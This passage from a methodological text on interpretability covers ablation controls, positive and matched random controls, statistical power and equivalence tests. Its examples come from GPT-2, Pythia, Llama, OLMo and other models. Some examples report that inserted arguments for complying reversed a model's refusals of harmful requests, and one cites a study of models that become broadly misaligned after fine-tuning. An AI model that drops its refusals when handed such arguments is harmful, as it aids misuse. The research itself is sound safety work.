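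The comparison is convincing evidence against the objection for the two smaller GPT-2 models and for Pythia-2.8B, where removing 443 random heads caused a drop of only 2.9%. In GPT-2 medium, ablating the five top induction heads alone had little effect, but ablating them when the rest of the group was already off caused a further drop of 18 percentage points.

The objection holds in GPT-Neo. Ablating random heads removed 63.5% of the advantage, and ablating random sets spread over the same layers as the group removed 97.1%, so the group's result provides little evidence about its particular heads. A similar comparison by layer is uninformative in Pythia-2.8B because the group filled more than half of many layers, so half of the supposedly random heads had to come from the group itself.

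Another check is to measure the loss on unrelated text. Ablating the whole group in GPT-2 small raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats and hardly changed the loss on the original random tokens, where there was nothing to copy. In GPT-2 large, the loss rose by 4.8 nats on ordinary text and by about 2 on the original tokens, so some of the damage was general, even though ablating random heads did much less harm to copying.

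Ye reports no joint ablations of random components, but removing two "hidden heroes", which ranked lower by gradient than by the effect of ablation, offers a partial comparison. It lowered performance on the sorting task by 13.9 points, compared with 25.4 for two gradient bloats. This suggests that the larger drop wasn't just the effect of removing any two components, but it doesn't show how much removing two random ones would lower performance.

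Testing an interaction requires a more specific comparison. To show that the 24 other heads in GPT-2 small were substitutes for the previous-token head, a researcher would ablate that head together with 24 random heads from outside the group. If the previous-token head's conditional effect were still close to 59 percentage points, the loss would reflect a generally weakened network more than substitution by the original 24 heads.

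Even a convincing joint effect can only be attributed to the set as a whole, and some components in the set may contribute nothing. Restoring one component at a time while the others stay off helps identify the ones that matter. With a redundant pair, restoring either one brings the behaviour back, while restoring an inert component changes nothing. If the behaviour requires at least two of three components, the researcher has to restore them in pairs.

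## Positive controls and matched random controls

The most direct test of whether an experiment can detect an effect is to run the same intervention and readout on something known to have one. If the experiment misses the known effect, it could easily have missed others, and its null results are weak evidence that an effect is absent.

### Four checks

Suppose a researcher ablates an attention head in GPT-2 small and the logit difference doesn't change. Four further measurements can help explain why.

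| Check | What the researcher does | What a good result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation check | Compares activations before and after the ablation | The ablation changed nothing, for example because of a coding error | Whether the ablation removed the relevant information, and whether the change could reach the readout |
| Positive control | Repeats the experiment on a component with a known effect | The readout can't move, or there are too few prompts to detect the known effect | Whether the experiment would detect a weaker effect |
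| Second outcome | Keeps the same ablation but records something else that it should change | The intervention doesn't work | Whether the first readout could have moved |
| Matched random control | Makes a random change of the same size at the same place | General damage explains an apparent effect | Whether the component does something that the readout misses |

A manipulation check is the easiest control to pass, because almost any ablation changes some values. The relevant information may still remain, so Jiang's refit check trains a new probe after the ablation to look for it.

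A positive control is useful only if its effect is known for the type of intervention being tested. On the indirect object task, the S-inhibition heads would be a reasonable choice because patching them clearly lowers the logit difference. The name mover heads would be a poor choice because they have backup heads. If ablating the name mover heads had no visible effect, the researcher couldn't tell whether the readout was faulty or the backup heads had compensated.

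### Positive controls that fail

Reblitz-Richardson describes a positive control that scored no better than chance. The experiment tested whether certain directions in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, such as the one associated with refusing a request, lie within a three-dimensional subspace that represents moral content. The score was the length of a direction's projection onto that subspace, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. Although this is a geometric measurement, a low score raises the same problem as a null result from an ablation.

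The positive control used directions already known to represent moral content, each held out in turn. At the last token before the model's reply, they scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 95th percentile of 0.557 for random directions that matched the variation in the model's activations. They didn't stand out from random directions, so a low score for the refusal direction couldn't show that it was unrelated to moral content.

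The cause was that activations at this token vary in only a few directions. Reblitz-Richardson measures this with the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Here the λ values are the variances of the activations along their principal directions. If the variance is spread equally over n directions, PR is n. PR was 14.7 at this token, compared with 40 to 63 at the tokens that contain the request. In a space of 14.7 dimensions, a random direction typically has a projection of about √(3/14.7) = 0.45 onto a three-dimensional subspace. The positive control scored about the same. Reblitz-Richardson describes the control as falling below the random directions, but 0.557 is their 95th percentile, so the comparison shows only that the control didn't score above 95% of them.

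The same control worked at the tokens containing the request, so the problem was where the measurement was taken. But a low participation ratio doesn't always cause this failure. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, activations at the equivalent token were also confined to few directions, but the moral directions scored 0.53 against a random reference of 0.48. Running the control is therefore safer than predicting from the number of dimensions whether it would work.

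A positive control can also fail because the researcher was wrong about its effect. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested sparse features in two Pythia models, at two layers each. It selected features that were active mostly before one particular token, removed each feature's contribution, and measured the increase in prediction loss. An ablation supported the feature's interpretation if it increased the loss on that token, and did so by more than it increased the loss elsewhere:

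S = (ΔL on the token − ΔL elsewhere) / standard error > 1.96

For the positive control, the experimenters used the gradient to find the direction in the residual stream that should most affect the token's logit, and ablated that direction instead. They also tested matched features, which were active about as often and as strongly as the selected ones but before other tokens.

| Setting | Positive controls detected | Positive controls with the wrong sign | Selected features supported | Matched features supported |
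|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 79% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 100% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 7% | 93% | 42% | 2% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 55% | 19% | 58% | 0% |

In Pythia-410M, the positive control often failed. At layer 8, ablating the gradient direction usually harmed predictions of the chosen token less than other predictions. This may be because gradients can be poor predictors of the effects of large changes. Because the control failed so often, the 7% detection rate does not measure the test's sensitivity. The same test supported 42% of the selected features at that layer and only 2% of the matched features, so it could detect some effects there, but how many it missed is unknown without a working positive control.

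In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of the positive controls across the two layers but supported only 40% of the selected features. Low sensitivity is therefore unlikely to explain most of the unsupported features, provided their effects would be as strong as the controls'. The 90% is probably somewhat too high, because the paper used the same score both to decide which settings had a valid control and to count detections.

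In another experiment in the paper, a failed positive control made the comparison uninformative. The experiment tested whether a method for labelling the stages of a mathematical solution could distinguish real solutions from scrambled ones. The positive control joined two independent solutions to the same problem, so it contained a genuine restart. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the method scored 0.39 on this control and 0.52 to 0.59 on the scrambled solutions. The experimenters had labelled the stages with a smaller language model than the method's designers used, and they drew no conclusion about the method.

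### A second outcome or a second intervention

When an intervention has no clear effect on one readout, recording another outcome can show whether the intervention worked at all. In Llama-3.1-8B, Reblitz-Richardson patched activations between matched pairs of requests and measured the change in refusal. The changes had a median of 0.029, a standard deviation of 0.31 and no consistent sign. In OLMo, the same kind of patch changed refusal by a consistent −0.083. The Llama result alone might have suggested that the patch was broken.

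But the patch worked, since it consistently changed Llama's moral judgement of the same requests. The refusal readout was near its ceiling because Llama already refused 83% to 100% of the harmful requests. The changes in refusal also became more erratic for more severe requests, which fits a ceiling effect.

This still doesn't show whether the patched information influences refusal. The information may affect how the model assesses a request without affecting whether it refuses. Reblitz-Richardson recommends testing requests of graded severity, including some that the model refuses about half the time, so that patching can raise or lower the refusal rate.

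These cases come from a single-author preprint on one research programme with four models, and each failure appeared in only one or two of the models. The preprint also reports only failures that were noticed. It can therefore show that such failures occur, but not how common they are or how often these checks would miss them.

A second intervention can reveal effects that an ablation misses. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, ablation failed to support 222 of the 405 features that had matched controls. The experimenters then activated each feature where it was normally inactive and checked whether this helped the model predict the associated token. It did for 100 of the 222, and neither intervention supported the other 122. Activation also missed 21 of the 183 features that ablation had supported.

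Redundancy would produce this pattern, as in the earlier OR example. However, we can't count all 100 as false negatives. The activation test had no matched controls, so some of its positive results may be general effects of adding a signal. The experimenters also hadn't chosen the activation test as the main test in advance.

### Random changes of the same size

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, studied an image classifier that combines Mamba blocks with attention blocks. Replacing a block's output x with its mean x̄ adds a vector to the residual stream:

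Δ = x̄ − x

To create a matched random control, they shuffled the entries of Δ and added the result instead. The shuffled vector has the same length and enters at the same place, but no longer corresponds to what the block computed. They repeated this with ten random shuffles and calculated

content effect = damage from the real ablation − average damage from the shuffled versions

In the smallest MambaVision model, ablating single blocks lowered accuracy by 0.08 to 1.13 percentage points. The content effect averaged −0.016 points and was clearly positive for only one of the 12 blocks. The block with the largest drop, 1.13 points, would normally count as the most important, but shuffled changes at the same place lowered accuracy by an average of 1.29 points. Its high rank therefore probably reflects the sensitivity of its location more than what the block computes.

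Kousar and Zia checked that their comparison could detect content by running it on two image classifiers without Mamba blocks. In DeiT-Small, the real and shuffled versions differed clearly in 7 of 12 layers, with the real ablation up to 4.2 points worse. In Swin-T, they differed in 8 of 12 blocks, with the real ablation up to 1.0 point worse.

These positive controls could show much larger differences, because ablating one block caused an average loss of 2.1 points in DeiT-Small and 1.7 in Swin-T, but only 0.34 in the smallest MambaVision. The typical content effect, divided by the total damage, was 0.20 in MambaVision, 0.24 in Swin-T and 0.91 in DeiT-Small. Content effects in MambaVision are therefore small mostly because the total damage is small.

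Single-block tests also missed the blocks' combined effect. Ablating all six attention blocks in the smallest model lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, compared with 7.8 for shuffled changes that kept the alignment between blocks. The 20.6-point drop was nearly seven times the sum of the single-block drops. The single-block results were accurate but poor evidence that the blocks contributed little.

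For a null result, a matched random control is most useful when the random change has an effect. If neither the ablation nor the random change moves the readout, the readout may be insensitive to any disturbance of that size at that place, and we learn little about the component. If only the random change moves it, the readout can respond to a disturbance there. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffled control lowered performance by 10.1 points and the real ablation by only 1.4.

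Shuffling can put large values in channels that are normally small, so the damage may come from an unnatural activation. Kousar and Zia therefore also tried keeping the size of every entry in Δ and randomly reversing its sign. In MambaVision, this gave nearly the same average result as shuffling.

One random draw isn't enough. For the first block of Swin-T, a single shuffle gave a content effect of 1.65 points, but the average over ten shuffles was only 0.32.

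Random changes can also reveal that a readout mostly measures disruption. Reblitz-Richardson added a direction associated with harmfulness to Llama's activations and counted how often the reply flipped between complying and refusing. An earlier, similar experiment had reported flips in 23% of cases but had no random control. Here, the harm direction flipped none of 100 replies at either of two strengths. For twenty random directions of the same size, the 95th percentile of the flip rate was 61% at one strength and 83% at the other.

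The harm direction consistently shifted the margin between the two kinds of reply towards the safe side, by 2.1 at the lower strength and 2.6 at the higher one. The random directions pushed the margins towards zero, where replies flip easily. A researcher who counted only flips would have missed the harm direction's effect and recorded a null result. However, the direction didn't reproduce the effect in the earlier experiment.

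### Thirteen ablations in a single-cell model

A series of null results can pass several of these checks and still be hard to interpret. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on measurements of gene activity in individual cells. Some researchers interpret its attention patterns as a map of which genes regulate which others. Kendiukhov tested whether the attention heads that best matched known regulatory relationships were important for predicting the effects of experimentally suppressing a gene.

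The readout measured how well the model's attention identified the genes that changed, averaged over 280 suppressed genes. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kendiukhov ranked all 324 heads by how well they matched a database of known relationships, then tested 13 ablation conditions, which included removing the highest-ranked heads, the lowest-ranked heads, a whole layer and random heads. In further experiments, Kendiukhov made attention uniform or switched off MLP layers.

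| Ablation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| 5 highest-ranked heads | 0.704 |
| 20 highest-ranked heads | 0.703 |
| 50 highest-ranked heads | 0.701 |
| All 18 heads in layer 14 | 0.704 |
| MLPs in layers 13 to 15 | 0.704 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |

None of the drops from ablating the highest-ranked heads was statistically significant, but the drop from ablating 20 random heads was. Every intervention that underwent a manipulation check changed the model's internal states, and ablating the highest-ranked heads changed its final logits 23 times as much as ablating the same number of random heads. Kendiukhov concluded that the relevant signal is distributed redundantly across the network.

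However, many of these ablations may have been unable to affect the readout. The baseline of 0.704 matches the score Kendiukhov reports for attention in layer 13 alone. If the readout came from that layer's attention, switching off heads in layer 14 or MLPs in layers 13 to 15 couldn't have changed it, because those components run after the attention in layer 13.

The paper doesn't confirm this explanation, but several of its results fit it. Ablating all the heads in layer 14 left the score exactly unchanged, as did switching off the MLPs in layers 13 to 15. The paper's list of statistical tests gives no p-value for the layer 14 ablation, as we would expect if all 280 scores were identical. The match with known regulatory relationships was strongest in late layers, so many of the highest-ranked heads may have come too late to affect the readout. Random heads would more often be in earlier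 layers, which could explain why ablating them did more harm.

The manipulation checks don't show whether the change reached the input to the layer where the readout was taken. A late head can have a large effect on the final logits and none on attention in an earlier layer, so the researcher would have to show this separately.

Ablating random heads gives only weak evidence that the score can move. The score dropped by 0.007, and by 0.0007, 0.0004 and 0.0028 in three other random ablations. Of those three drops, only the last was significant. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the study has no decisive positive control but cites signs that the evaluation is sensitive, such as the fact that simple statistics about each gene predicted the affected genes well. This shows that the evaluation can identify a good predictor, but not that it could detect the loss of an important head.

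The ablations therefore support neither absence nor redundancy. Absence would require evidence that ablating a head that mattered could have changed the score. A joint ablation with a much larger effect than the single ones would be evidence of redundancy, because it would suggest that other components can do the same work as the ablated head. But removing 50 of the highest-ranked heads together lowered the score by only 0.003. Those heads may still have substitutes, but the joint ablation gives no evidence of them.

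A better test would compare regulatory and random heads from the same layers, all before the readout, and include a head whose removal is known to lower the score. Separate evidence supports Kendiukhov's broader claim that attention adds no predictive information. Adding attention scores to the simple gene statistics changed their combined score by only −0.0004.

### Grading the controls

The main weakness of positive controls is that researchers tend to choose components with large, well-known effects. An experiment that detects a drop of 2 in the logit difference may still miss a drop of 0.1. Passing such a control is therefore little evidence that the experiment can detect weak effects, so researchers should use controls with a range of effect sizes.

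One way to do this is to ablate a known component only partly. If A(x) is its normal activation and a is the replacement value, the partial ablation uses

A(x) + λ(a − A(x))

where λ = 1 is a full ablation and λ = 0.1 moves the activation a tenth of the way. The researcher first uses a large set of prompts to measure the effect at each value of λ, because the effect may not shrink in proportion to λ. The next step is to repeat the planned experiment many times with its normal number of prompts and count how often it detects each effect.

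Suppose the measurement detects a drop of 2 every time, a drop of 0.5 in 80% of repetitions and a drop of 0.1 in only 12%. A null result for another component would then be fairly good evidence against a drop of 0.5, but almost no evidence against one of 0.1. The next section uses such detection rates to calculate how much a null result should count.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* includes a simple physical example of graded testing. A method inferred a hidden quantity from the difference between what entered and left a simulated process. It recovered a hidden charge of 1.192 per event when the true value was 1.200. But it missed hidden charges of 2.5% and 5% of the total, although they were far above the statistical noise, because it counted only differences of at least 6%. The large positive control alone would not have revealed this limit.

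The positive control for sparse features was not graded in this way. The experimenters chose the direction that, according to the gradient, should affect a token most. A real feature may affect the same token only slightly, so the 90% detection rate in Pythia-160M applies to strong effects, and the rate for weaker ones is probably lower.

Kousar and Zia also used a strong control. They tested how much the input-dependent parameters of Mamba blocks matter by freezing them at fixed values. For the control, they gave a small Mamba language model a task in which it could predict the second half of a sequence only by copying the first. The model's loss was 5.81 nats lower on the second half than on the first. Freezing either of two sets of parameters reduced this advantage to less than 0.5 nats.

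The positive control on copying shows that the freezing worked. But copying depends almost entirely on the frozen parameters, and the control used a different model and readout, so we can't infer from it how small an effect the same method could detect in MambaVision. Freezing all the input-dependent parameters in a single MambaVision block lowered accuracy by at most 0.23 points. Freezing them in all six Mamba blocks of the smallest model lowered it by 1.14 points, about one and a half times the sum of the single-block drops.

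Sometimes an intervention needs to be tested at several strengths. At the start of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, Reblitz-Richardson inserted an argument that a harmful request was acceptable. In the first experiment, this changed none of seven refusals, which suggested that the model's decision was already fixed. In a later series with arguments of increasing strength, the strongest changed 6 of 10 refusals, and 5 of 10 in a repeat. The samples are small, but the later results are enough to reject the claim that the model can't reverse its decision.

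Even a graded response needs a matched random control. A continuous readout inside the model also moved steadily towards compliance as the text became stronger, but about one in five random directions moved as far, so Reblitz-Richardson didn't count this as specific evidence about refusal.

A control should resemble the tested component in more than effect size, ideally acting in a similar layer, at the same token, and through a similar route to the output. In Llama, removing harmful content changed refusal when Reblitz-Richardson patched layer 12, but not layer 16. A successful control at layer 12 would therefore not validate a null result at layer 16.

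### Models with known circuits

In an ordinary language model, even the positive controls are uncertain, because researchers have to infer their effects from other experiments. Researchers can instead use a model whose circuit is known because somebody designed it.

Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers know which component calculates each variable, so they can check whether an ablation experiment finds those components. InterpBench, a collection from 2024, contains models that are trained, rather than directly compiled, to behave like known programs even when activations are copied between inputs. If a component represents one of the program's variables, replacing its activation with one from another input should change the output exactly as changing that variable would. Replacing the activations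 of components outside the circuit should leave the output unchanged.

These models let a researcher measure sensitivity directly:

1. Choose the replacement value and readout that the real experiment will use.
2. Measure each component's true effect on every possible input, or on a very large sample.
3. Run the planned experiment repeatedly with its normal number of inputs.
4. For each size of effect, calculate the share of known components that the experiment detects.
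5. Calculate how often it wrongly detects components outside the circuit.

The second step is necessary even when the program is known. For example, resampling an edge that carries only token positions has no effect. If the researcher counted that edge as a missed component, the measured sensitivity would be too low.

Results from compiled transformers may be too optimistic for ordinary models, because a compiled transformer usually contains one mechanism for each step, without the backup heads and overlapping functions that training can produce. A researcher could design a model with two copies of the same mechanism to test whether the experiment detects redundancy. InterpBench models have more realistic weights because they are trained, but a component outside the intended circuit may still have an effect under interventions that the training didn't cover.

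Sensitivity measured in a designed model can't be applied directly to GPT-2 or Llama. A failure is easier to interpret than a success, because an experiment that misses a known component in a simple model is unlikely to be reliable in a more complicated one.

A researcher could also plant a known effect in the model under study. For example, they could add a small signal to one head's output that raises the right answer's logit by a chosen amount, then test whether ablating that head reveals the added contribution. Repeating this with signals of different strengths would give a graded control at the same layer and token as the component of interest. A signal that acts directly on the logits wouldn't show whether the experiment can detect a head that works through other components, so testing that would require a separate signal that also works through them.

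## Statistical power, equivalence tests and the weight of a null result

An ablation result is "not significant" when the measured change is small compared with the noise in the experiment. This can happen because the true effect is small or because the noise is large. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes how medical researchers confuse the two. One trial compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although the planning calculation had called for 1,800. If a worthwhile difference existed, the trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result, the same as the usual false-positive rate when there is no difference. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the 95% confidence interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points in the cure rate.

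A confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, so it shows which effects a null result hasn't ruled out. Altman and Bland (2004), in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, criticise a trial report's conclusion that removing children's adenoids doesn't prevent ear infections. The trial's confidence interval included an 18% absolute reduction in risk. The trial was designed to detect a reduction of 25%, so it may have been good evidence against an effect that large, but not against a smaller one that patients would still want.

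### The minimum detectable effect

Suppose a researcher ablates an attention head on 100 independent prompts, and the change in logit difference varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the average, is

SE = 1/√100 = 0.1

At the usual 5% level, an average is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, here 0.196. A true effect of exactly 0.196 would pass only half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. For an 80% chance of passing, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors from zero:

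minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 0.28

Halving this figure takes four times as many prompts, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of their number.

If the estimate is 0.02, the 90% interval is 0.02 ± 1.645 × 0.1, or about −0.14 to 0.18. An effect of 0.28 now looks unlikely, although the experiment had a 20% chance of missing an effect of that size. The minimum detectable effect describes an experiment before anyone has seen the data, whereas the interval also uses the estimate. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of models that become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning, counts a null result as evidence only against effects above the minimum detectable effect. This rule is sensible when a paper reports only "not significant", but the interval is more informative when available.

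The minimum detectable effect is also a poor basis for comparing components. If one head has an estimated effect of 0.22 and another has 0.15, both with a standard error of 0.1, only the first is significant. But the difference between them is 0.07, with a standard error of about 0.14 if the estimates are independent, so there is little reason to include only the first head in the circuit. Reblitz-Richardson describes a similar error in an analysis of 11 prompt pairs, where one patch's effect exceeded its minimum detectable effect and another's didn't. A direct comparison of effect sizes with 23 pairs showed a difference of degree rather than kind.

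### Two one-sided tests

To claim that an effect is negligible, a researcher has to show that it lies within the equivalence margin, between −δ and δ. The standard procedure comes from drug research, where a manufacturer must show that the body absorbs a generic drug about as well as the original. It tests two hypotheses separately:

- the true effect is −δ or lower;
- the true effect is δ or higher.

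If the data reject both at the 5% level, the researcher can call the effect negligible by that margin. This reverses the burden of proof, because a noisy experiment now fails the test instead of producing a convenient null result. For an estimate of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.1, the results are:

| Margin | p-value against −δ or lower | p-value against δ or higher | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
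| 0.2 | 0.014 | 0.036 | Effect is within the margin |
| 0.1 | 0.115 | 0.212 | Not shown |

Checking whether the 90% interval lies inside the margin always gives the same answer as the two one-sided tests. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, notes that the more familiar 95% interval corresponds to an ordinary significance test against zero. Here the 95% interval extends to 0.22, beyond the margin of 0.2, even though the equivalence test passes. The 90% interval is the right one because each test allows a 5% error on one side, and the true effect can't lie beyond both margins at once.

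An equivalence test can also have too little power. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, give a formula for the chance of passing. When the true effect is exactly zero, it reduces to

chance of passing = 2Φ(δ/SE − 1.645) − 1

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and a negative result counts as zero. With 100 prompts and a margin of 0.2, a component with no effect at all would pass only 28% of the time. With a margin of 0.1 it could never pass, because even an estimate of exactly zero would have an interval from −0.16 to 0.16. An 80% chance of passing would take about 214 prompts for the larger margin and 856 for the smaller.

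Knopov and Shvai wrote their paper after one such failure. They had compared two ways of training a model, with two training runs each, and couldn't show that the results were equivalent within 0.01. They later calculated that the design had about a 3% chance of succeeding, and that they would have needed 12 runs per method for 80% power even if the methods were identical.

### Choosing the margin

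A researcher who has seen an interval from −0.14 to 0.18 can pass an equivalence test by choosing a margin of 0.2. Any result passes if the margin is wide enough, so the 5% error rate holds only if the data did not influence the margin. Fixing the margin beforehand also forces the researcher to decide how small an effect must be to count as negligible.

The choice of equivalence margin needs a reason. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compares two types of probe and sets the margin at 0.03, twice a tolerance of 0.015 that the study had measured. *Making two action heads agree* (2026), which studies models that generate actions through two output heads, uses known cases to set its margin at 2%. Controls whose true effect had to be zero gave upper limits of at most 1.44%, and the weakest mechanism that the paper treats as real had an effect of 5.93%.

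In circuit analysis, a margin should also depend on how many components the researcher intends to leave out. GPT-2 small's average logit difference on the indirect object task is 3.56, so an effect of 0.2 is less than 6% of that. But the published circuit omits 118 of the model's 144 heads. If each contributed 0.2 and the effects were additive, they would total 23.6, more than six times the whole logit difference. Finding that each head's effect is within a margin of 0.2 therefore doesn't show that the omitted heads are negligible as a group. Showing that requires ablating them together and testing the combined effect against its own margin.

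### Bounds computed from the data

A researcher who didn't fix a margin in advance can still report the smallest margin at which the data would have passed the equivalence test, which is about 0.18 in the worked example. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports such margins for null results about language models that score research proposals, and calls them exclusion bounds because the data rule out larger effects. Calling two things equivalent also requires judging that any effect below the bound is too small to matter, which can't be determined from the data.

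Even a statistically significant estimate has an exclusion bound. In one of Zhang and Yang's comparisons, the effect was 0.21 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.37 and an exclusion bound of 0.34. An attempt to replicate the effect in another model gave a null result with a bound of 0.43. They class this result as inconclusive because an effect of that size would be hard to call negligible.

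*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports a much tighter bound. The study altered activations inside language models and then asked the models whether anything had changed. The main score was the probability of ranking an altered run above an unaltered one, where chance is 50%. Across 11,216 pairs of runs from two models, the score was about 50.07%. Ferrara inverted the equivalence test to find the smallest margin at which it would pass. At the 5% level, the data excluded an advantage over chance of 0.11 percentage points, but not one of 0.10.

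With so many pairs, an ordinary significance test is almost useless for this question. On a related scale where zero means no discrimination, the estimate was 0.0039 and its 95% interval excluded zero, so the effect was statistically significant but negligible. Ferrara also checked that the method could detect a strong effect. A model trained specifically to report these changes was right in all 200 test runs.

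The bound covers sampling error but not every other source of error. Ferrara dropped pairs that contained an unreadable answer. Treating those answers as no evidence of a change, which is also defensible, moved the estimate from 0.0039 to −0.1217, a shift 32 times as large as the original estimate. The bound also applies only to the yes-or-no answers, and a very precise null result on one readout can coexist with a clear effect on another. One model's answer never varied, but its stated confidence distinguished altered from unaltered runs with a score of 64.7%.

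### Prompts from the same template

The calculations so far assume that prompts are independent. But prompts from one template share wording and structure, so a head with an unusual effect on one will probably have a similar effect on the others.

Suppose the 100 prompts come from ten templates with ten prompts each, and that 30% of the variance in effects is between templates. The standard error is then

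SE = √(0.3/10 + 0.7/100) = 0.19

and the minimum detectable effect rises from 0.28 to about 0.54. The 90% interval around the estimate of 0.02 widens to about −0.33 to 0.37, after the usual correction for having only ten groups. The result no longer passes a margin of 0.2. Filling the same ten templates with a million names wouldn't solve the problem, because only the second term in the formula shrinks and the standard error can't fall below 0.17. The researcher needs more templates.

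*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a minimum detectable effect of 0.335 standard deviations from 195 test items, and concludes that any effect is smaller than 0.4. But the items came from only 75 prompts, and if items from the same prompt were perfectly correlated, the minimum detectable effect would be about 0.54. The paper acknowledges this, so it limits its conclusion to the individual items.

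Knopov and Shvai show that a larger test set reduces the noise from test items but not the variation between training runs. Thousands of prompts on one copy of GPT-2 small can support a precise claim about that copy, but they can't show whether a head would be dispensable in a model retrained from a different random initialization.

### Readouts that more prompts can't repair

More prompts reduce random noise, but they can't reveal an effect that the readout doesn't register at all. If a readout registers a fraction c of the true effect and the noise per prompt stays the same, the number of prompts needed for the same statistical power grows by a factor of 1/c², so a readout that registers a tenth of the effect needs 100 times as many prompts.

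Reblitz-Richardson recommends calculating the minimum detectable effect before running a larger experiment. A power table lists this effect for each sample size, using the variation in existing data. In Llama-3.1-8B, Reblitz-Richardson wanted to compare how much of a patch's effect on refusal, and on moral judgement, came from a small part of the activation. This meant dividing by the patch's total effect on refusal, which was close to zero and unstable because the model already refused nearly all the harmful requests. The resulting ratio had an interval from −2.3 to 4.9, and the table showed that no feasible sample size would make the estimate precise enough. Reblitz-Richardson then turned to patches that removed harmful content, since those could still change the model's refusals.

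An equivalence test does not protect against a saturated readout, and saturation may even make the test easier to pass. In Zhang and Nanda's patching experiment, restoring a harmful head could lower the answer's probability by 0.03 at most, so with enough prompts every such head would have passed a test with a margin of 0.05. Yet the negative head that the probability metric missed had produced 73% of the largest possible drop. *Making two action heads agree* avoids this error by dividing each effect by how far the readout can move and then testing the ratio. If the readout can hardly move, the ratio is too uncertain to pass.

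Readouts that count events can produce a false appearance of precision. When Reblitz-Richardson's first argument for complying changed none of seven refusals in GPT-OSS-20B, the bootstrap interval had zero width. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, and resampling seven zeros always gives zero. A better method is to find the highest flip rate, p, that would still produce no flips in n trials 5% of the time:

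(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For seven trials, this gives an exact one-sided 95% bound of 0.35, so the data were compatible with the argument changing a third of refusals. The later result, in which a stronger argument changed 6 of 10, doesn't contradict this bound, because it came from a different intervention. The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n, which gives 0.43 for seven trials. This is too high, but the approximation is close for larger samples, and for 100 trials both methods give about 3%.

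Generated text can also be an insensitive measurement, because it changes only when another word overtakes the model's first choice. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studied whether a model's explanation of its answer depends on a hint that had influenced the answer. In Qwen3-1.7B, interventions on the model's activations had exactly zero effect on the written explanation in 1,126 of 1,164 measurements. An interval from 0 to 0 here reflects the coarseness of the readout and doesn't establish equivalence.

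### The probability of a dependence after a null result

Bayes' rule combines what a researcher believed before an experiment with how well the experiment distinguishes the two possibilities. Suppose that, when there is no effect, the experiment gives a null result 95% of the time. If its sensitivity to an effect of the expected size is s, then after a null result

odds of dependence = previous odds × (1 − s)/0.95

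If the prior probability of dependence is 50%, a null result lowers it to 10% when the sensitivity is 90%, but only to 49% when the sensitivity is 10%. At a sensitivity of 5%, as in the trial of treatments for bleeding veins, the probability stays at 50%, so the null result provides no evidence.

Researchers can estimate the sensitivity with a graded positive control. In the earlier illustration, the experiment detected a drop of 0.5 in the logit difference 80% of the time and a drop of 0.1 only 12% of the time. Starting from even odds between an effect of a given size and no effect, a null result lowers the probability of the larger effect from 50% to 17%, but that of the smaller effect only to 48%. A single probability that the component "matters" would hide this difference, so the researcher has to state the effect size in question.

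The starting odds matter too. If a head's large direct effect had made dependence 80% likely beforehand, a null result from a test with 90% sensitivity would still leave a 30% probability of dependence. People can reasonably disagree about the starting odds and still use the same sensitivity to update them.

Reporting only that a result was null also discards the evidence in the estimate. In the worked example, an effect of 0.28 has an 80% chance of detection, so knowing only that the result was null leaves a 17% probability that the true effect is 0.28. But an estimate of 0.02 is about 29 times as likely if the true effect is zero as if it is 0.28, so using the estimate lowers that probability to about 3%.

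Repeating an experiment helps only if the repetitions can fail independently. Suppose that, if the dependence exists, there is a 30% chance that the readout cannot detect it, and otherwise the experiment detects it 90% of the time. If the dependence is initially as likely as not, one null result leaves a 27% probability that it exists. Five null results with the same readout leave 23%, and further ones would not lower it below that. A researcher who treated the five as independent would calculate less than 1%. After the first null result, a second one from a readout that is 90% sensitive and doesn't share the first readout's flaw would lower the probability from 27% to 4%.

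Counting null results can mislead even when there is no blind spot. In another of Altman and Bland's examples, only 5 of 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots found a significant reduction in deaths after a heart attack. Combined, the trials showed a highly significant reduction of 22%. Counting 19 null results against 5 positive ones would have led to the wrong conclusion, because most of the trials were too small to detect the effect reliably. When several ablation experiments measure the same effect, researchers should combine the estimates instead of counting how many were significant.

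### "Not established" or a bounded absence

Eftekharizadeh proposes that a positive result must pass a control before it counts as evidence of a causal dependence, while a negative result supports only the conclusion "not established". Eftekharizadeh argues that each experiment tests only one intervention at one place and strength, with one readout, so it can miss an influence that depends on another direction in activation space, a nonlinear encoding or an untested component.

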